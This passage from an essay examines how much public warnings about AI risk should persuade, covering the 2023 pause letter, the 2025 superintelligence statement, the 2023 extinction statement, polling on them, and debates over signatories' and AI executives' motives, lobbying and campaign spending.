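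Fortune reported more than 1,100 signatories when news of the pause letter broke on 29 March (Kahn, 2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, staff at Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, but nobody from OpenAI did. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that contained no request for his company to stop anything.

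Most signatories only had to fill in a form, and the burden of a pause would have fallen on others. The organisers wrote in the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that their demand concerned "a very small pool of actors", meaning the few companies able to train a model beyond GPT-4. Mostaque ran an AI company, but it was best known for an image generator, which a pause would not have affected, so his signature was hardly a statement against interest. The DeepMind and Microsoft employees who signed are a better example of one, because they publicly asked their own employers to stop.

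Signing the 2023 letter was so easy that people signed it in other people's names. Early versions of the list included Altman, Bill Gates, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, none of whom had signed. Anthony Aguirre, one of the founders of the Future of Life Institute, confirmed to Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. The institute blamed a leak before publication and began checking names. The false Altman signature mattered more than the others because, for a few hours, the head of the leading AI company appeared to be asking his own company to stop, which would have been the most informative signature on the list.

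### Musk's new company

On 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter, Musk registered X.AI in Nevada, according to a filing described in Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The press didn't find the filing until April, so people who read the letter when it came out didn't know that Musk, one of its most famous signatories, was starting a competitor to OpenAI.

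A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI and given its competitors time to catch up, as the blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues. Musk, who signed the letter, had warned about AI for years and may well have meant what he signed. But as a competitor he had a reason to sign whether the danger was large or small, so his signature should do very little to change a listener's view of the danger.

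Musk's interest in X.AI is not a reason to discount the other signatories, who owned no part of the company. It could have influenced them only through the institute that organised the letter. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and found the suspicion "quite hilarious". Tegmark is an interested party too, but his claim was specific and others could contradict it. The institute had also named two of the outside experts its staff consulted, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Reuters still headlined its story *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

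### Critics with interests of their own

Some of the experts in that headline had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", which the institute had cited in the letter's first footnote. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to deal with present harms, including exploited workers, data taken without permission and power concentrated in a few companies.

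They also objected to the organiser and traced the letter to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the people AI already harms. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI". The group also described academics as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley".

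The two main suspicions about the motive behind the 2023 letter, hype and sabotage, are hard to reconcile. Hype would mainly have benefited OpenAI by making GPT-4 sound formidable, while sabotage would have benefited OpenAI's rivals by holding back GPT-4's successor. Nobody from OpenAI signed and its chief executive criticised the letter, which fits sabotage better than hype, but neither suspicion explains why a retired professor would sign.

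The critics had stakes as well. Gebru and her colleagues had built their reputations on research on present-day harms, and public worry about runaway machines might have drawn attention away from their work. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, an AI company. By the standard they applied to the institute, a listener should discount their reply about as much as the letter. But their best arguments, such as that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", don't depend on who makes them.

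### Why people signed

Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask what they had meant by signing. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of these signatories had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

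The signatories wanted to draw attention to AI development, which they all thought was moving too fast. Some wanted to give nervous companies an excuse to slow down, some wanted regulators to act, and others wanted the public to notice. Their concerns ranged from extinction to phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in Johannesburg, said that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

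Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, and they admit that the sample is very small and unrepresentative. About three-quarters of the people they emailed contributed nothing. Signatories who fully agreed with the letter may have felt less need to explain themselves, so the interviews may exaggerate the disagreement. But the interviewees had no obvious reason to invent doubts that made their own signatures look careless.

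People can only sign a letter or not sign it, so the list of names doesn't distinguish those who half agree from those who fully agree. Similarly, the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model can say "high" but not how high. In the interviews, everyone agreed that AI development was moving "too fast". Many signatories did not mean to endorse the view that AI might destroy civilisation, so readers were wrong to treat the list as 30,000 votes for it.

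### Polls about the pause

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they were for or against "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those polled, 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% somewhat supported it.

That introduction could have pushed people towards agreeing, so a few days later YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the think tank Rethink Priorities ran another survey on 14 April, reported in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). They left out the figure of 1,000 signatories because they suspected it signalled the expected answer.

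| Poll | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April, 20,810 adults | A letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders, and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, a third of 1,000 citizens | No letter | 57% | 22% |
| Same poll, another third | The letter, worded as on 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| Same poll, the last third | The letter, and critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened valuable research | 60% | 20% |
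| Elsey and Moss, 14 April, 2,444 adults | A letter from "some" technology leaders, and the contrary view of "other technology leaders" | 51% | 25% |

The three-way test is the closest anyone came to measuring the effect of the list of names, and it found a difference of 4 points. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 7 or 8 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or 10 points. Some people in the group that read nothing about the letter had probably heard of it anyway, which would shrink the difference.

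Elsey and Moss found less support, possibly because their respondents learned that technology leaders disagreed with each other. But their survey also had a neutral option, which 20% chose, and drew participants from a different pool. Elsey and Moss were concerned that people might be forming opinions on the spot about a subject they had hardly considered, and found that 72% worried about AI little or not at all in daily life.

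None of these pollsters told respondents that Musk, one of the signatories, was starting an AI company. Respondents judged anonymous "technology leaders", so the results can't show how much knowing this would have reduced the letter's credibility.

These polls also don't show whether the letter changed anyone's mind, because all of them were taken after it. In January 2023, before the letter, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency regulating AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. In April, after the letter, Elsey and Moss asked a very similar question and estimated 70%, which suggests more caution about AI. But the share expecting AI to do more good than harm also rose between the two surveys, from 9% to 48%, which suggests less. Differences in method probably explain much of both increases.

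### The superintelligence statement

The institute published its second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The demand had no end date and no threshold like GPT-4. According to a repost of the statement, the institute wrote in the preamble that it aimed to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

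The signatories were more varied than in 2023. The institute lists them in its launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now carries a later date. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed too. Other signatories included two American evangelical leaders, Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, Prince Harry and Meghan, Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am.

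The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, when a pause would have held back his competitors, but by 2025 his own company was among those racing to build superintelligence. The Daily Beast pointed out that Altman had warned about the dangers of superintelligence, but he didn't sign either. A signature from one of them would have been much stronger evidence about the danger than their refusals are, because a company head has strong reasons to refuse a ban on the company's main project whether the risk is high or low.

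Signatories again disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

The press covered the statement extensively, and much of the coverage was about the celebrities. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince first. The technology site The Decoder ran a wearier headline, *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The news agency AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) mentioned briefly that the institute "campaigns against the dangers of AI", which is about as much disclosure of the organiser's interest as most readers got.

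Governments and companies mostly carried on as before. Within days of the 2023 letter, a policy group asked American regulators to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its framework on AI ethics. The institute said its letter had added to the momentum for such action. The 2025 statement did not lead to a ban, and the companies kept developing AI. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until that summer, dismissed it as too vague to turn into policy.

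### The organiser's numbers

With the statement, the institute released a poll that was part of a 2025 survey, which also asked Americans whom they trust on AI. According to the press release, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

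His own poll doesn't support the 95% figure, which includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, even people with no opinion and people who want something milder than a ban. The relevant number is 64%, still a clear majority. The exaggeration resembles the one in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's jar experiment, where advisers with a stake inflated estimates that would otherwise have been useful.

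As a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute needs donors, attention and a cause that matters, though nobody accuses it of wanting to sell anything. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It is also an organisation of sincere believers who would issue a warning whatever the evidence, so its decision to publish one tells a listener almost nothing. Listeners have to rely instead on who agreed to sign, but the institute chose whom to ask, the wording and the timing, and it reports only those who agreed. The list of signatories would be much more informative if it also gave the number of people asked.

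The institute's poll can't show whether the statement changed opinion, because people answered it before the launch, and later surveys don't isolate the statement's effect either. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems in June 2026. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few days earlier, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026). If the statement was meant to make the subject urgent, it had not done so by then, though voters might have found the subject even less urgent without it.

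### What thousands of signatures add

Treating signatures as independent evidence gives absurd results. Suppose each one is very weak evidence, only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. A thousand independent signatures would then multiply the odds that the risk is high by 1.1 to the power of 1,000, a number with 42 digits, and every reader of the pause letter should have been almost certain that the risk was high.

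The signatories were not independent, since many had read the same arguments and all were responding to the same text. Suppose they signed because of one argument circulating in their profession, which would have convinced them 80% of the time if the risk were high and 50% of the time if it were low. Then a reader can learn from the list only that the argument convinced them, and the likelihood ratio is 1.6 whether the list has twenty names or thirty thousand. A reader who started at 20% should move to about 29% and stay there as the list grows.

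The signature totals are uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put the pause letter above 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute's page shows 31,810. The 2025 statement had 134,015 by August 2026, some of them apparently through a second sign-up site with lighter checks, which plex (2025) noted on launch day in *Statement on Superintelligence*. The 2025 total is about four times the institute's figure for the pause letter, but the difference doesn't measure any change in the danger.

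The first idea, that a long list adds little when signing requires no sacrifice, holds up fairly well for judging the danger, and the small effect in YouGov's test is consistent with it. But the number of signatures does matter for the aim that the institute stated in 2025. An engineer who privately thinks the race is reckless, and assumes that colleagues would laugh, learns something useful from seeing a few hundred of them on a list. Reiner, one of the interviewees in 2023, hoped that the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. That cover depends on how many people sign and how recognisable they are, even if none of them sacrificed anything.

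### When opponents agree

The institute and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* both emphasized the breadth of the coalition, which included Bannon and Rice, who agree on very little. There is a good theoretical reason to care about that breadth. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, extended Crawford and Sobel's analysis to two advisers. It found that consulting a second adviser always helps the listener if the two are biased in opposite directions, but adds nothing if they are biased in the same direction.

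A made-up example shows how much more persuasive signatures from both left and right could be than signatures from one side. Suppose a listener starts with a 20% belief that the risk is high, and sees a 50% chance that AI danger is simply a left-wing cause, which people on the left always endorse and people on the right never do. If it isn't, people judge the evidence independently, and each signs 60% of the time if the risk is high and 30% if it is low. Two signatures from the left raise the listener's belief only to 24%, because partisanship would also explain them. One from each side raises it to 50%, because the signature from the right rules partisanship out.

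But if the listener never suspected partisanship, any two signatures raise the belief to 50%, whoever the signatories voted for. American opinion on AI in 2023 was close to that case, so a coalition of left and right answers an objection that few people were making. Elsey and Moss found no difference between the parties in support for a pause. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos found that 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, according to Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*.

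Bannon and Rice may also have disagreed less on this question than on others, since populists on the right and regulators on the left both distrust large technology companies. Neither is an expert on AI, so their agreement is better evidence that a ban could win support from both parties than that superintelligence is dangerous. Signing may have hurt Bannon politically, because it put him at odds with a Republican administration that wanted faster AI development.

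Nobody seems to have tested whether the coalition adds credibility, by showing some people the statement with signatories from both parties and others the statement with signatories from only one. The second idea therefore rests on theory, which predicts that opponents add credibility only when they disagree on the matter in question. The sceptics of 2023 suspected commercial rivalry, hype and a preoccupation with the far future. To answer them, the institute needed the signature of someone whose company the ban would stop, or of a critic like Gebru who thinks the organisers worry about the wrong things.

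## The 2023 extinction statement signed by the heads of AI companies

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of the three had signed the pause letter two months earlier.

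More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Of the first 50 signatories, 20 then worked for companies that build AI models, and about as many were academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The rest include a congressman, a former UN disarmament official and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The center confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leader from Meta signed, and CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face on the list.

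Signing the statement committed no one to any action, so audiences can't tell from a signature alone whether a company head signed out of fear, for publicity, or in the hope of a law that would shut out rivals. Signing carried some risk, since a regulator or lawyer could quote the signature after an accident, but it was a much smaller sacrifice than agreeing to stop training models. Academics also risked little by signing, but a listener who ignores everyone on a company payroll still has more than half of those 50 signatories left, and many other researchers without company ties share the concern.

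### What the public thought

Three days after the statement's launch, Rethink Priorities began asking American adults about it online. From 2,407 usable answers, adjusted to match the population, it estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question used "support" and "oppose" instead, the figures were 58% and 22%. A majority of every age group was in favour, although adults under 25 were the least keen.

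Most people who agreed with the statement were not very worried about AI. Rethink Priorities also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, the most common was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. About 68% worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. A random person from this survey had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the think tank's April survey, where 50% would mean no difference. The center's press release cited an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, so the signatories were probably telling most people something they already partly believed.

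To find out why people disagreed with the statement, the think tank Rethink Priorities recruited another 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the 342 comments from those who disagreed into themes, and a comment can fall under more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 comments |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
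| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

The researchers did not list distrust of the signatories as a theme. They gave a heading even to the objection that AI has no body, which two people raised, so complaints about greedy chief executives would presumably have had one too if more than a handful of people had made them. The closest comment they quote is "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which accuses the signatories of gullibility rather than greed. Another person complained that the tech giants had escaped responsibility for social media, but gave AI's benefits as the reason for disagreeing with the statement.

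This doesn't show that the public trusts company heads. The question was about a sentence, and neither write-up mentions showing respondents the names, so many of them may not have known that any chief executive had signed. The French and Dutch doctors in the drug-funding trials behaved in much the same way, and hardly reacted to a company's stake when nothing prompted them to think about it. Rethink Priorities also warns that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations, and it didn't weight this second sample to match the population. (It isn't a disinterested pollster. Its write-up includes advice for people who want to persuade the public about AI risk.)

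### Three suspicions

Commentators have taken much more interest in the signatories' motives. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, sorts the commentators' theories into three: company heads warn in order to advertise their products, to distract people from the harm AI does now, or to obtain rules that keep out competitors. He thinks all three are false.

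Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the best recent case for the advertising theory in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that a company hoping to sell shares at a trillion-dollar valuation needs investors to think its technology is the most powerful in history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. He accepts that the danger may be real and thinks the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to, so evidence that a chief executive is sincere doesn't refute his argument.

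The distraction theory was at its strongest in 2023. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that talk of human extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, which suited the technology companies. *Nature* ran an editorial that summer, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". By 2026 the neglected harms had changed somewhat, and Alexander summarizes the theory as the claim that every inch of newspaper devoted to extinction leaves an inch less for plagiarism and water use.

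Regulatory capture is the most popular of the three, according to Alexander. The most prominent advocate of this view in 2026 is David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI czar, who called the alarm a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wants product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products do, instead of government approval of models before release. A large company can spread the cost of an approval process over far more sales than a start-up can.

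In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for campaigns in which sincere and self-interested people want the same rule. The phrase refers to laws in the American South that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers liked the laws because they removed legal competition for the day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, with AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers.

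Andreessen uses the comparison to Baptists and bootleggers to discredit the campaign, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad, because whether Sunday closing reduced drunkenness doesn't depend on who made money from it. The comparison also depends on the Baptist and the bootlegger being different people, which is doubtful for someone like Amodei.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

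Only the distraction theory has had a proper experimental test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and some British. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports these effects of the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading nothing. A "clear" effect is one that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

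| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, not clear |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not clear |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |

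Only one figure in the lower three rows is negative, the fall of 0.42 points in May, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. If the distraction theory were right, all three rows would be negative. Reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about extinction and, if anything, more worried about the other risks too. In every group, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

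The experiments don't fully test Bender and Hanna's complaint. A survey respondent can give two dangers high ratings at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from hearing three years of speeches.

Events since 2023 offer some evidence on whether company heads used extinction warnings to distract the public from present harms. The warnings grew louder, but present harms still became a bigger political issue. A Gallup poll cited in the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. Anger about data centres and jobs made the industry's political groups cautious before the November elections. The anger might have been greater without the talk of extinction, but if company heads meant to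 distract the public, they had little success. Amodei is especially unlikely to have had this motive, because he has also warned that AI could eliminate large numbers of white-collar jobs.

### Who warns and who doesn't

If extinction warnings were good for business, most executives who profit from AI should be giving them. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, checked this in December 2024 by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said. Elon Musk was the only current head who had explicitly said that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear "overhyped". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and in 2024 he thought nothing companies would build in the next year came close to such a risk. Jensen Huang,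 whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the newsletter cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

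This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon had profitable businesses before ChatGPT and didn't need to convince investors that AI would change everything. The advertising theory better fits companies that depend on AI and have to keep raising money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* made this distinction in March 2026. Stressing AI's dangers reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising but frightens consumers.

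Consumers do seem frightened. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, and several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Amodei wrote a long, cheerful essay in October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". If the threat of extinction appealed to customers, one would expect to see some of it in the companies' paid advertising. Serazio has studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the ones he describes sell efficiency, offering help with book clubs and children's fan letters.

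Investors' reactions are harder to judge. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by September both it and OpenAI were worth close to $1 trillion. But Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was dismissing the danger. Investors evidently will pay high prices for AI without hearing warnings of catastrophe, and nobody seems to have tested whether such warnings lead them to pay more.

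### Where the money goes

A company's political spending is harder to fake than a speech, if one can tell what the money is for. Lobbying totals don't help much with that, because lobbyists can argue for a rule as easily as against one, and companies that warn about AI risk and companies that don't are both spending heavily. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. In the third quarter, those two and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in total, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying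 as AI labs talk antitrust*.

Campaign donations are more revealing because they show which side a donor supports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that AI donors funded opposing campaigns, although the Campaign Legal Center treats more than $180 million in gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as one influence operation. OpenAI's president and investors back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network as aiming to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First started months later to counter it and supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition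 that the money not be spent on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores of New York.

Two weeks before the extinction statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. His testimony is the best single piece of evidence for the capture theory. But when California tried to impose binding safety duties on such models in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A company seeking regulation that would protect it would more naturally have negotiated the details. OpenAI could reply that it prefers one federal law to fifty state laws, which is a reasonable position but also a convenient one while Congress has passed no such law. Overall, its conduct looks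 less like an attempt at capture than like a pattern of warning publicly in general terms and opposing specific rules once they are drafted.

Anthropic spends money supporting the regulation it publicly asks for, which rules out the simplest accusation, that it doesn't really want that regulation. The spending doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because a company that wanted rules in order to hurt its competitors would also pay for them.

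### Warnings from before the companies

Alexander's best argument is that if company heads warn about AI because they have companies, they shouldn't have been warning before they had them, but Amodei and Altman were. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he had a job in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a debate about the danger of superintelligence with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI, Amodei said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. Altman wrote in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

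Alexander also retells a story from The New Yorker about OpenAI in 2017. Amodei had hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that the AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman now helps fund Leading the Future, and Amodei helps fund its opponent. Their disagreement about regulation seems to be at least nine years old, so the share sales of 2026 do not easily explain either man's position.

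Some invented numbers show how much more a warning should move a listener if it came before the speaker had a company. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of becoming convinced that the risk is high if it is high, and a 20% chance if it is low. Before they have a company, they warn only when convinced, so the likelihood ratio is 4, and a warning raises a listener's probability that the risk is high from 20% to 50%. Afterwards, there is also a 50% chance that they find it profitable to warn, whatever they believe. They now warn 90% of the time if the risk is high and 60% of the time if it is low, so the ratio falls to 1.5, and the same warning raises the listener's probability only to 27%.

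On these numbers, Amodei's 2013 warning is better evidence than his 2026 one. This is odd, because he knows far more about AI now, and in 2013 he was judging machines that nobody had built. The early warning shows that he was sincere, but not that he was judging well, since he was arguing among people who had made the same danger their cause. Alexander has long been part of that community, so he is an interested party on this subject too.

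Altman's record is less steady than Amodei's. In June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that some great companies would appear before then. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. By that November he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. In September 2026 he warned the Security Council again.

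The Obsolete Newsletter argues that he believed what he said in 2015 and softened it as investors and regulators began to matter. One reader replied that the same record fits a man who played up the danger while it helped OpenAI, founded as a safety organisation, raise money, and who stopped when the warnings threatened profits. The accounts disagree only about whether he was sincere in 2015. Both make his later statements poor evidence, because in both he adjusts what he says to what the company needs.

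### Sincere and self-interested at once

Greed and fear tend to go together with AI, because both come from the belief that AI will be enormously powerful. Someone who believes this has reason to fear AI, to expect a fortune from it and, quite possibly, to want to be the one who builds it. None of these reasons apply to people who think AI is a slightly better search engine. So one would expect the founders of AI companies to be unusually worried about AI even if they were all honest. Much of the argument about motives overlooks this and treats evidence of greed as evidence against fear.

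AI company leaders' interests probably shape their proposed remedies more than their warnings. According to Axios's summary, Amodei thinks a responsible company should build the most powerful AI before reckless rivals do and put strong safeguards on it. He may be right. But this conclusion also allows someone worried about AI to run a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, and someone who wanted to believe it would find it easy to do so sincerely. Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic is about the remedy, so it stands even if everything in the 2013 transcript was sincere.

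The three suspicions therefore do not apply equally to everyone. Distraction has little support for anyone. Advertising does not explain the industry as a whole or what companies tell consumers, but nobody has ruled it out for what OpenAI and Anthropic tell investors, especially in Serazio's version, which does not require anyone to intend it. Capture fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, Google or Meta, which all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, and Anthropic could be completely sincere and still fit it. None of the three explains why professors signed, since they had no shares to sell and no competitors to shut out, though some academics think the executives who signed were disingenuous.

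A sincere company head has a good reason to decline Sacks's challenge to slow down and ask for nothing, even though accepting it would be a costly signal. If one company slows down alone, its rivals catch up and the danger is much the same, so even a pure Baptist would ask for a law that binds everybody. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all asking for strict limits by the start of December 2026. Listeners cannot tell from that request alone which of the companies are bootleggers.

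Listeners can learn more from the details of the law a company head supports. A bootlegger wants a rule that costs every company the same amount, because it burdens small companies most, and has no use for a rule that would cost the largest companies most. Sacks prefers product liability, and whatever its merits as policy, it is useful to ask company heads about it. A chief executive who believes their product could kill people, and who wants a government licence to sell it but doesn't want to be liable for the deaths, should explain why.

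## Warnings from people who left AI companies

A chief executive can warn about AI and keep both the job and the shares, but employees who resign over the danger give up at least a salary, and often stock worth more than a house. Resigning is therefore a much better candidate for a costly signal than signing a statement. It counts as one if a sincere person would accept the loss and someone seeking money or attention would not, which depends on how much the employee gave up and what they could expect in return.

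### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had thought that general AI was decades away, but told The New York Times that he now expected it sooner. He denied that he had left to criticise Google, which he said had acted responsibly.

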